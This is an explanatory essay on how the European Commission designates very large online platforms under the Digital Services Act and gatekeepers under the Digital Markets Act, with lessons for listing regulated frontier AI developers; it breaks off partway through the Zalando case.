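# How the EU designates very large platforms and gatekeepers, and what this teaches about keeping a list of regulated AI developers

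## Why do some laws name the companies they regulate?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) are two European Union laws of 2022 on online services. The strictest rules in both apply only to a small group of services and companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides case by case which ones belong to that group, a step called designation, and publishes the results as a list. The law firm Slaughter and May counted 28 services on the DSA list after three additions in August 2026 (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). In April 2026 the DMA list held seven companies, which had 23 listed services between them.

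Most laws describe the kind of business they regulate without naming any companies, and businesses work out for themselves whether the description fits. Naming companies is worth the extra trouble when the duties are heavy and only a few firms should bear them, because wrongly including or omitting a firm then has serious consequences. Lawmakers face the same choice with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

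### Definition, licence or designation

The simplest way to set out which firms a law covers is to write a definition that each firm applies to itself. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties, and they can check this in their own accounts. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) drafted a similar clause for AI, which defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The advantage of this method is speed, because a firm that crosses the threshold takes on the duties at once, without an official having to identify it first.

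When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, nobody else may know which ones it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, points to an earlier AI policy in New York under which organisations decided for themselves whether it applied to them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which an organisation stays silent and outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the rule or is not covered by it.

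A licensing scheme instead puts the burden on the firm, which must get the regulator's approval before carrying on the activity. (Registration is milder, since the firm files its details but does not need approval.) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something close to a licence, in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Governments could also make access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part, which would put developers outside the scheme at a serious disadvantage because those chips are scarce. Licensing gives the regulator a list with little effort, because firms identify themselves when they apply. But somebody still has to define which activity needs a licence, and a firm that believes its work falls outside the definition will not apply. Licensing also makes every applicant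 wait for approval, including those whose work is harmless.

Under designation, the regulator compares a firm with the criteria in the law, decides whether it qualifies, and publishes its name if it does. The firm may dispute the decision in court, but it cannot claim it did not know it was covered, and competitors, researchers and journalists can look up who is on the list. The drawback is that a firm may be well above a threshold for months without any special duties, because those duties follow from the decision and not from the firm's size.

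Real laws mix these methods. Both EU procedures start with an element of self-assessment, because the Commission relies first on figures that companies publish or send in, although it may designate a company that fails to report. Neither law lists company names in its text, and the DSA's short history shows why. When the EU adopted the law in October 2022, Temu and Shein did not yet operate online marketplaces in the Union, according to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). Both started in the spring of 2023, and a year later the Commission added them to its list without needing a new law.

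### What the two EU laws are for

The DSA deals with illegal content online and with wider harms to society, such as disinformation. Its duties come in tiers. The lightest apply to every intermediary service. Further duties apply to hosting services, and more to online platforms and marketplaces. The heaviest apply only to very large online platforms and very large online search engines (VLOPs and VLOSEs), which reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The legislators explained in the preamble that services of this size may cause societal risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller platforms.

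After designation, the provider must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and also before it introduces any function that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment has to cover:

- the spread of illegal content;
- effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
- effects on elections, civic debate and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being.

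The provider must then reduce the risks it has found, for instance by changing its recommendation algorithm or content moderation. Once a year it pays an independent organisation to audit its compliance, and the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months.

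The DMA is about economic power. Many businesses can reach their customers only through a handful of platforms, whose owners can set the terms. The law's stated aim is markets that are "contestable and fair". According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), a market is contestable if other firms can overcome the barriers to entry and challenge the large platforms on the merits of their products. Fairness concerns the balance of rights and obligations between a platform and the businesses that depend on it. A gatekeeper is a company with at least one core platform service that is an important gateway between businesses and users. The law lists the kinds of core platform service, which include search engines, app stores and cloud computing. In April 2026 the seven gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

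A gatekeeper's main new duties are rules of conduct. The European Commission's *About the Digital Markets Act* gives examples. A gatekeeper must give businesses access to the data they generate on its platform, and must let them offer deals to their customers outside the platform. It may not rank its own products above rivals' products, or stop users from removing preinstalled apps. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. The Commission has already fined Apple and Meta.

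The Commission designates services under the DSA and companies under the DMA. Each DMA decision also lists which of the company's services the rules apply to. Alphabet, for example, is one gatekeeper with eight listed services, including Google Search and the Android operating system. AI lawmakers face the same choice when they decide whether to regulate models or the firms that make them.

### Training compute and the few developers

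The DSA uses user numbers to decide which platforms to designate as very large. AI laws need a similar criterion, and so far lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a growing reliance on compute thresholds in the regulation of general-purpose AI around the world.

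Training a typical language model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is just over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

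The appeal of this number is largely practical. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that among models of the same type, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that training compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The most compute-intensive models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Bommasani and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, which gives it time to prepare if a law will cover it, whereas it can measure a model's abilities only after training and the model's effect on the public only after release. Compute is still only a stand-in for danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold American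 lawmakers have favoured, to be especially likely to cause catastrophe.

The threshold rests on the assumption that dangerous models come from a few developers and that a regulator can find out who they are. Many proposals for governing AI depend on this assumption, usually without much discussion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should give a structured argument for why each system is safe enough. A footnote defines those developers as the organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, a definition that "currently covers a handful of private companies". Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten.

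For some years the assumption had a solid physical basis, which Caputo (2025) describes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Capability came mainly from scale, and scale required huge quantities of scarce chips and energy. A regulator who tracked both could see which companies were at the frontier and predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

A list based on training compute can go out of date in several ways, one of which is that models can become more capable without using more training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a Californian bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that the governor vetoed that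 same month. Such models owe part of their strength to the computation they use while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more and more developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

The companies at the frontier also change. The examples of frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues gave in March 2025 came from eight companies, three of them Chinese. One example was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has only about 32 billion parameters. By the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold, so QwQ-32B was probably below it.

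Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should target companies, because the set of companies at the frontier changes far more slowly than the set of models. This seems right but incomplete. The approach would have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI would have been on any list of companies, but it works less well for a newcomer that reaches the frontier cheaply.

### Three faults of a list

A list of regulated firms can omit firms that belong on it, include firms that do not, and change too late.

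Bommasani and colleagues argue that a threshold based on a developer's general size may miss key players. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that is small by the usual business measures but has built highly influential models. Head count would also be a poor measure of the influence of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

A threshold based on head count or revenue would also include the wrong firms. A large insurer that is only trying out AI tools would be listed, because those figures measure the whole business, not just its AI work. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted avoids most of this problem because it counts only money spent on developing advanced AI, though it would miss a developer that reached the frontier on less than $1 billion a year. Listing firms needlessly creates paperwork for them and also takes up the time of a regulator that has few technical experts.

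Raising a threshold wrongly includes fewer firms but misses more that should be regulated, and lowering it does the reverse. A regulator can reduce both errors by examining each firm closely, but that takes time, and the list goes out of date in the meantime. It may still include firms that have shrunk and omit firms that have grown.

Adding a service to the list can take a long time, as it did with ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 120 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the DSA's threshold. In February 2026, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish the procedure by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* (2026). The decision came on 31 August. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT,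 Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI then had four months to comply, so the extra duties begin to apply about fifteen months after it published its user figure.

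## How does a service become a very large platform under the DSA?

Two articles of the DSA set out the procedure that put ChatGPT on the list. Article 24 requires providers of online platforms and search engines to publish how many people use their services. Article 33 sets the threshold at 45 million users and requires the Commission to designate the services that reach it. The Commission cannot designate any other kind of service, however popular. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and also spreads it to the public at their request, as social networks and marketplaces do. Private messaging and cloud storage that only supports someone else's website do not count.

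### Publishing the user numbers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) required providers to publish their first figures by 17 February 2023, three months after it entered into force. Since then they have had to publish new figures at least every six months, on a public part of the service's website or app. Each figure covers one service, so Google reports YouTube and Google Maps separately.

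Providers count active recipients, meaning everyone in the EU who uses the service or is exposed to its content in a given month, with or without an account. Someone who uses both the app and the website should be counted only once where possible. The definition can still lead to disputes about how to count.

The published figure is an average over the previous six months, so it understates the current size of a fast-growing service. Suppose a service has 30 million users in January and gains five million every month. By June it has 55 million, but its average for the half-year is 42.5 million, below the threshold. If growth continues at this pace, the next half-yearly figure will be 72.5 million. A regulator who relied on the routine reports would see the service jump from just under the threshold to far above it.

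Article 24(3) therefore allows the Commission to ask a provider for a figure that is current at the time of the request. The Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the provider in its country of establishment, can do the same. Either can also demand an explanation of the calculation and the data behind it, but not personal data. According to the preamble, authorities should be able to request more frequent reports from services that may grow quickly, and high turnover or market value can be a sign of such growth. A coordinator with reason to think a service has reached the threshold must inform the Commission.

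### From the figure to the decision

Under Article 33(1), the stricter rules apply to a service that has at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The Commission must designate any service that reaches this threshold, because under Article 33(4) it "shall" adopt a decision. The Commission does not have to show that the service has caused harm, and it does not weigh revenue or market share. However, Article 33 sets no deadline for the decision.

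Before deciding, the Commission consults the member state where the provider is established, or takes account of what that country's coordinator has reported. It can use the figures the provider has published, the provider's answers to requests under Article 24(3), or "any other information available to the Commission". That last phrase means the Commission can designate a service even if its provider publishes no figures or ignores a request.

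Under Article 33, the Commission must let the provider comment before designation only if the Commission relies on information other than the user figure that the provider has published, whether it requested that information or found it elsewhere. It must then send the provider its preliminary findings and allow 10 working days for a reply. It must take due account of any reply but can make its decision without one. Ten working days is not long, but the question is usually just whether the service has at least 45 million users in the EU.

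The Commission then notifies the provider, the national coordinator and the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national coordinators sit. The Commission must also publish the list in the EU's Official Journal and keep it up to date. The stricter duties begin four months after the notification, and the provider's first risk assessment is due by that day. The European Commission's *Very large online platforms and search engines* says the provider also needs an internal compliance function, a public archive of its advertisements and a recommendation option that does not rely on profiling users.

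WhatsApp is a recent example. It is mostly a private messaging service, but its Channels feature, which lets people send updates to a broad audience, is an online platform. Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first six months of 2025, according to Aaj TV's *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). In January 2026 the Commission announced that it was considering designation, and it adopted the decision later that month. Private messages, calls and documents remain outside the definition of a platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had until mid-May 2026 to comply, more than ten months after the end of the period covered by the user figure.

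### Why 45 million?

The legislators reasoned that once a service reaches a tenth of the EU's population, its risks "may have a disproportionate impact in the Union".

During drafting, an internal European Commission panel that checks the quality of impact assessments asked the drafters how they had chosen the 10% threshold and which existing platforms it would cover (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2020). The Commission argued that user numbers are a direct and objective proxy for a platform's reach, and that the largest platforms, with more than 45 million users, were the ones that academics and the groups it had consulted already considered riskiest. It therefore checked the threshold against platforms it already knew about, which is sensible but does not explain why the threshold should be 10% rather than 8% or 12%.

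Article 33(2) keeps the threshold at about 10% of the EU's population. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new population, in whole millions. It does this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under powers granted in the main law. After an adjustment, the next 5% change is measured from the new population.

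The threshold is unlikely to be adjusted soon. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) put population growth at only 2.7 million, whereas 5% growth would be about 22 million. Even that much growth would raise the threshold only to about 47 million.

This adjustment follows population, so the Commission could not use it to lower the threshold if, for example, new recommendation software made smaller platforms much more influential. The legislators would have to amend the law to do that. The threshold rules address technology only in Article 33(3), which allows the Commission to set a method for counting active recipients and requires that method to take account of market and technological developments.

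Setting the threshold at a tenth of the population is reasonable for a law about reach, because that share means much the same from year to year. Training compute has no such stable base, so a rule for adjusting a compute threshold would have to follow something that changes much faster than population.

### The services on the list

The Commission designated its first 19 services on 25 April 2023, less than ten weeks after the deadline for the first user figures. *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines* (European Commission, 2023) lists them as 17 platforms and two search engines. The later changes in the table come from the Commission's list as of 6 November 2026.

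| Date of decision | Change | Services on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | First 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Search | 19 |
| 20 December 2023 | Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos added | 22 |
| 26 April 2024 | Shein added | 23 |
| 31 May 2024 | Temu added | 24 |
| 10 July 2024 | XNXX added | 25 |
| 27 May 2025 | Stripchat's designation ended | 24 |
| 26 January 2026 | WhatsApp added | 25 |
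| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox added | 28 |

The 28 services consist of 25 platforms and three search engines: Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT. All 19 of the original services are still listed and make up about two thirds of the total. Google has five entries, Meta has three and Microsoft has two (LinkedIn and Bing). The other 18 include marketplaces, pornographic sites, an encyclopedia and a games platform. Ireland's coordinator is responsible for 17 of the 28.

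The services also differ greatly in size, though all fall into the same legal tier. YouTube's figure is 416.6 million monthly users, more than nine times the threshold, while Roblox's is 46.6 million and XNXX's is exactly 45 million. On the figures shown, a threshold of 60 million would have left out XNXX, Roblox, WhatsApp and Reddit.

Most of these numbers come from the providers themselves. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* notes that all three services had declared that they met the threshold. The list gives only "above 45" for Booking.com and Pornhub, and the Commission made that finding itself for Pornhub.

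The numbers are also not always recent. In November 2026 the list still showed 108 million users for Shein, a figure the company had reported in February 2024, and WhatsApp's figure was more than a year old. A reader therefore cannot use the list to tell how close a service now is to the threshold. The old figures do not affect the legal status of either service, because both remain designated until the Commission decides otherwise.

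### The Commission's review of its own procedure

The legislators gave the European Commission the job of checking early whether the threshold was capturing the right services. The Commission reported in November 2025, by which time it had designated 23 platforms and two search engines and had ended one designation. It found that it had designated more services than its original impact assessment had estimated, and that they covered a wider range of categories than it had foreseen. It concluded that the threshold was "well calibrated" to capture services that may cause systemic harm to society.

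Its main examples were Shein and Temu, the two marketplaces that arrived after the EU had adopted the law. Shein reported its 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. Temu reported about 93.7 million users by October 2024, some months after its designation. The Commission took these cases as proof that the process is fast and effective. (The review places the designations of Temu and XNXX in April 2024, although the Commission's own list has them in May and July.)

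The two cases show that the threshold can catch newcomers, but they are weaker evidence that 45 million is the right number. Both companies reported about twice that many users, so a considerably higher threshold would have caught them too.

The finding that designations exceeded the estimate is also ambiguous. It could mean that the law adapts well to a growing market, as the Commission believes, or that the threshold was too low. The Commission's discussion of Article 33 does not examine any platforms with fewer than 45 million users, so it cannot show whether the threshold misses services that belong on the list.

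The Commission was also assessing a procedure that it runs itself, so it had an interest in a favourable answer, and it stressed that the report was not intended to reopen or reconsider the DSA. Readers can easily check the counts of designations against the public list, but "well calibrated" is the Commission's own judgement, and an outside evaluator might have asked harder questions.

The Commission was more cautious about the categories of service than about the number. It observed that services increasingly combine functions that fall under different legal definitions. Zalando, for instance, shows its own products alongside those of outside sellers. The Commission also said that services built on AI may count as online platforms or search engines. If it found that one did, the strictest duties would apply once that service had enough users. It considered the existing definitions adequate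 for now, but warned that advances in generative AI might force it to revisit that conclusion in its next evaluation, due by 17 November 2027. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine nine months after that warning.

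## How does a company become a gatekeeper under the DMA?

The DSA uses a single number to decide whether a platform or search engine goes on the list. The DMA uses a more complex test because it deals with economic power, and a popular service does not always give its owner power over other businesses. Wikipedia, for example, counts as very large under the DSA, but businesses do not sell anything through it.

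Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) describes what a gatekeeper is and then sets numerical thresholds. A company that meets all the thresholds counts as a gatekeeper unless it can show that, exceptionally, it does not fit the description.

### The three requirements

Under Article 3(1), the Commission must designate a company if:

- it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market;
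- it provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users;
- it has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one in the near future.

The DMA's term for a company is "undertaking", which means the whole corporate group, including every business it controls directly or indirectly. Meta therefore could not exempt WhatsApp from the DMA by putting it in a separate subsidiary. The DMA can apply to a group headquartered anywhere, as long as it offers its services to users in the EU.

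A business user is anyone who uses the service commercially to provide goods or services to end users, such as a hotel on Booking.com or a developer in Apple's App Store. All other users are end users.

A company can become a gatekeeper only if it provides at least one of ten kinds of core platform service: online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Advertising counts only if the company also provides one of the other nine.

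### The figures that create a presumption

Words such as "significant" and "entrenched" leave plenty of room for argument. Article 3(2) narrows it by attaching figures to each requirement.

The law presumes a significant impact if the group had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market capitalisation of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. If a company's shares do not trade publicly, an equivalent fair market value can be used instead. In either case, the group must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states. The choice between turnover and market value matters for young companies because one year of high market value is enough, even if the company earns little in Europe, whereas turnover must stay above the threshold for three years and includes only sales in the EU.

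A service is presumed to be an important gateway if, in the last financial year, it had at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. An annex to the law explains how to count them. The same service must meet both thresholds, so the number of business users alone can decide the outcome. Meta removed business users from Facebook Marketplace, and in April 2025 the Commission took the service off the list because it had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

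Finally, the law presumes an entrenched and durable position if the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

The DMA's user threshold, unlike the DSA's threshold of 45 million, does not change with the EU's population. Article 3 allows the Commission to use delegated acts to update the method of counting users, but not to change the thresholds. Inflation therefore makes the two financial thresholds slightly easier to reach every year, much as falling computing costs make a fixed compute threshold easier to reach.

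The three-year condition has the largest effect on a list's accuracy. Suppose that 2025 was the first financial year that ChatGPT averaged at least 45 million users in the EU, and that it counts as a search engine under the DMA as well as the DSA. The presumption then could not apply to OpenAI before the end of 2027, more than a year after the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA. The wait makes sense in a law about entrenched positions, because a service that is popular for one year may lose its users in the next. The Commission can act sooner by investigating a company that doesn't meet the figures, since the third requirement also covers a position that is only foreseeable. However, that company has no duty to notify the Commission.

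### A worked example

Tarn, an invented company, runs a marketplace, a video-sharing platform and a messaging service in twelve member states. Its financial year is the calendar year.

| Tarn's figures | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU turnover | €6.1 billion | €7.9 billion | €8.8 billion |
| Average market capitalisation | €58 billion | €69 billion | €82 billion |
| Marketplace: monthly end users | 47 million | 52 million | 58 million |
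| Marketplace: yearly business users | 11,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Video platform: monthly end users | 38 million | 61 million | 90 million |
| Video platform: yearly business users | 12,000 | 20,000 | 31,000 |
| Messaging: monthly end users | 70 million | 72 million | 75 million |
| Messaging: yearly business users | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,500 |

At the end of 2026, Tarn fails the turnover test because its 2024 turnover was below €7.5 billion. It passes the market capitalisation test, which depends only on 2026, and it operates in more than three member states. The law therefore presumes that Tarn has a significant impact.

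The marketplace has been above both user thresholds for three years, so it satisfies the other two presumptions and makes Tarn a presumptive gatekeeper. The video platform has many more users by 2026, but it had only 38 million end users in 2024, so it cannot qualify until a year later. The messaging service has 75 million end users but has never had 10,000 business users, so the presumption does not apply to it.

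If the video platform stays above both thresholds in 2027, Tarn will have to report it as a further service. Because Tarn would already be a gatekeeper, only the user figures would count, and a fall in its share price would not remove the duty to report.

### The duty to notify and the 45 working days

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission without delay, and within two months at the latest. The notification must include the relevant figures for each core platform service that meets the user thresholds. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to designate the company. The company must comply with the DMA's rules of conduct within six months after the Commission lists the service.

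Tarn would therefore have to notify by the end of February 2027. If its information were complete, the Commission would have to decide by early May, about four months after Tarn met the criterion, and the duties would apply from early November. But because the criterion includes a three-year wait, the duties would begin almost three years after the end of 2024, the first year the marketplace exceeded both user thresholds.

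The first designations followed this timetable closely. The DMA began to apply on 2 May 2023. Two months for notification and nine working weeks for the decision lead to the beginning of September, and the European Commission dates its first designations to 5 September in its review of the law. (Its public list has 6 September.)

More recently, Apple notified the Commission on 27 November 2025 that its advertising service, Apple Ads, and its map service, Apple Maps, had met the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed ten weeks later, on 5 February 2026 (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026). The Commission has the same 45 working days to reject weak arguments or open a longer investigation into serious ones.

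The DSA sets no time limit for designation, and designating ChatGPT took ten months. The DMA's fixed period of 45 days is therefore one part of its procedure worth copying. Its weakness is that the 45 days do not begin until the information is complete.

A company might try to avoid designation by not notifying the Commission. The Commission can then request the information and set a deadline. If the company fails to supply everything needed for a decision, the Commission may designate it using the information available. If the company does supply everything, even after the deadline, the ordinary procedure applies, with its 45 working days. A company that stays silent can therefore still be designated, and it loses the chance to supply its own figures. The Commission has to know whom to ask, but a service with 45 million users in the EU is hard to overlook.

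### One company, several services

The company is the gatekeeper, but under Article 3(9) the Commission must also list in its decision each of the company's core platform services that is individually an important gateway. The rules of conduct apply to those services. Tarn's marketplace would come under them in 2027, but its video platform and messaging service would not.

The actual list has many such gaps. According to the professional body Engineers Ireland, in the first round of decisions in 2023 the Commission accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. Alphabet and Microsoft still became gatekeepers because of their other services. Samsung had no other service on the list, so it did not become a gatekeeper.

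Some DMA rules also affect a gatekeeper's unlisted services. For instance, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a listed service with personal data from any of its other services without the user's consent. Alphabet therefore needs consent to combine a person's Google Search data with data from Gmail, even though Gmail is not on the list.

Because the user thresholds apply to each service separately, whether a service qualifies can depend on where its boundary is drawn. A service with 60 million end users is over the threshold, but it would fall below if it were counted as two services with 30 million each. The Commission lists iOS and iPadOS as two operating systems but treats the App Store as one service, which Apple has challenged in court. Meta challenged the listing of Messenger, but the General Court, which hears such cases first, upheld the listing, according to the European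 Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*. An AI law that listed models individually would face a similar problem, since somebody would have to decide whether a new version of a model is a separate model.

The same brand can also appear on both EU lists for different reasons. WhatsApp is on the DMA list as a messaging service, but on the DSA list only for its Channels feature.

### The companies on the list

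The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* shows how the 23 services listed at the end of 2025 divide among the seven gatekeepers:

| Gatekeeper | Listed services | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping, online advertising | 8 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, Meta Ads | 5 |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, iPadOS, Safari | 4 |
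| Amazon | Marketplace, Amazon Advertising | 2 |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Windows | 2 |
| Booking | Booking.com | 1 |
| ByteDance | TikTok | 1 |

Alphabet, Meta and Apple account for 17 of the 23 services. The list has six intermediation services, four social networks, four operating systems, three advertising services, two messaging services, two browsers, one video-sharing platform and one search engine. It has no virtual assistants or cloud computing services, although the law covers both.

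The list has changed little since September 2023, when the Commission designated six companies with 22 services. The Commission added iPadOS in April 2024 and Booking in May 2024, and removed Facebook Marketplace in April 2025. The DSA list grew from 19 services to 28 in a little over three years. The difference is partly due to the DMA's three-year condition, which keeps newcomers off its list, so the list's stability does not necessarily mean that it is accurate.

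The next additions are likely to be Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU. Neither meets the thresholds, but after opening investigations in November 2025, the Commission took the preliminary view that both are important gateways anyway (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). In early October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to adopt the decisions the following month, though the date could slip. On 30 November, *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen* (Dobler, 2026) reported that the Commission wanted to impose additional duties on the two services as gatekeepers. The count of 23 services may therefore already be out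 of date. Adding both would bring it to 25, but the number of gatekeepers would stay at seven because Amazon and Microsoft are already on the list.

### The two procedures side by side

The Commission also gets less warning under the DMA than under the DSA. The DSA's half-yearly figures cover even platforms far below 45 million users, so anyone can see a service approaching the threshold. Under the DMA, a company has to notify the Commission only once it has met every threshold, including the three-year condition. Article 3 does not require the company to publish its figures, and the public list names the services without giving their user numbers, so outsiders cannot use the list to check how close a service is to the thresholds.

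| | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit listed | An individual online platform or search engine | A company, together with each of its core platform services that is an important gateway |
| Quantity measured | Average monthly active recipients in the EU over six months (at least 45 million) | EU turnover or market value of the group, plus monthly end users and yearly business users of each service, with the user thresholds met three years running |
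| Who reports | The provider publishes its figure at least every six months, and the Commission can request a current one | The company notifies the Commission within two months of meeting all the thresholds |
| Deadline for the Commission's decision | None | 45 working days after it receives complete information |
| Time to comply | Four months after the Commission notifies the provider | Six months after the Commission lists the service |

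## Who measures the threshold, and can the number be trusted?

Both laws rely on companies to count their own users. This is practical because only the company has the account records and access logs, but the company also has the most to lose from a high figure. The count can vary greatly with the definition of a user. In 2023 Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had either 83 million users or about 30 million, and a court had to decide whether it belonged on the DSA list.

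### Whom the DSA counts

Under the DSA, a person is an active recipient of an online platform if they see or hear content that the platform spreads, or give it content to host. They don't have to buy, click or comment, so someone who looks at one listing in a month counts as much as someone who shops every day. An active recipient of a search engine must submit a query and see results. According to the preamble, providers may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking of individuals, and should leave out people who come across their content only incidentally, for instance through another company's search engine.

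The DSA has no detailed counting method beyond this. The Commission can set one in a delegated act, but Euronews (2025) reported in March of that year that it had not done so, so figures could differ from company to company. The law firm A&L Goodbody, in *Zalando v Commission* (2025), warned that two providers' figures may therefore not be comparable.

### Whom the DMA counts

The DMA is more precise, because its annex sets out what makes someone an active user of each kind of core platform service. Four examples show how the tests vary:

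| Service | An end user counts in a month if they | A business user counts in a year if it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace or app store | log in, search, click, scroll or buy at least once | lists at least one item or makes at least one sale |
| Search engine | use it at least once, for example by making a query | has a business website in the search index |
| Messaging service | send or receive at least one message | uses a business account or exchanges messages with an end user |
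| Operating system | use a device that runs it | publishes, updates or offers at least one app for it |

The company counts each person once per service, however often they return. If people can use the service without logging in, the company must submit two figures, one for logged-in users and one that also includes logged-out users, identified for instance by cookies or internet addresses. The monthly average covers "the largest part" of the financial year, so the company can ignore a single unusual month. Each business account normally counts as one business user. A company that supplies incorrect figures can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover.

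These tests are hard to apply to some services. Facebook Marketplace let private individuals and small traders sell side by side, and the Commission used "power sellers" as a stand-in for business users, according to the law firm De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation*. In June 2026 the General Court annulled Marketplace's original designation. Meta had limited the number of listings per user in July 2023, two months before the Commission's decision, and the Commission had not explained how businesses could still sell there after the change.

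### Four entries on the DSA list

The European Commission's list of very large platforms reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits for LinkedIn. The first figure is lower than the number of active recipients, because the DSA also counts people who read a LinkedIn page without logging in. The second counts visits, and the same person may make several. The number of active recipients is therefore somewhere between 45.2 million and the sum of the two figures, 177.7 million. LinkedIn belongs on the list anywhere in that range, though its logged-in users alone put it above the threshold by less than half a percent.

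A company can be designated while telling the public almost nothing about its size. Booking.com's figure of "above 45" million is enough for designation, but a footnote reserves the Commission's right to take action over the duty to publish user numbers. In its first statement, in February 2023, Amazon also reported only that it had more than 45 million users, according to the General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), and the Commission sent its preliminary findings five days later. The list now shows 181.3 million users for Amazon's store, four times the threshold.

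The Commission gives no more exact number for Pornhub either, although it made that finding itself. According to a note, the Commission may still dispute how providers calculated the figures they supplied.

Precision matters little for most of the listed services because they are far above the threshold. Even if every provider had overstated its users by a fifth, only XNXX, Roblox, WhatsApp and LinkedIn (on its logged-in figure) would fall below 45 million after correction. Zalando is a special case because the dispute is about which of its users count.

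### The Zalando case

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers use the same website through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme is an online platform under the DSA, because it is the only part of the business where Zalando stores and spreads information from others. In early 2023 Zalando reported that about 83.3 million people used its site each month, according to Courthouse News, but insisted that far fewer should count. The Commission used the full figure when it designated Zalando that April, and the company sued in June.

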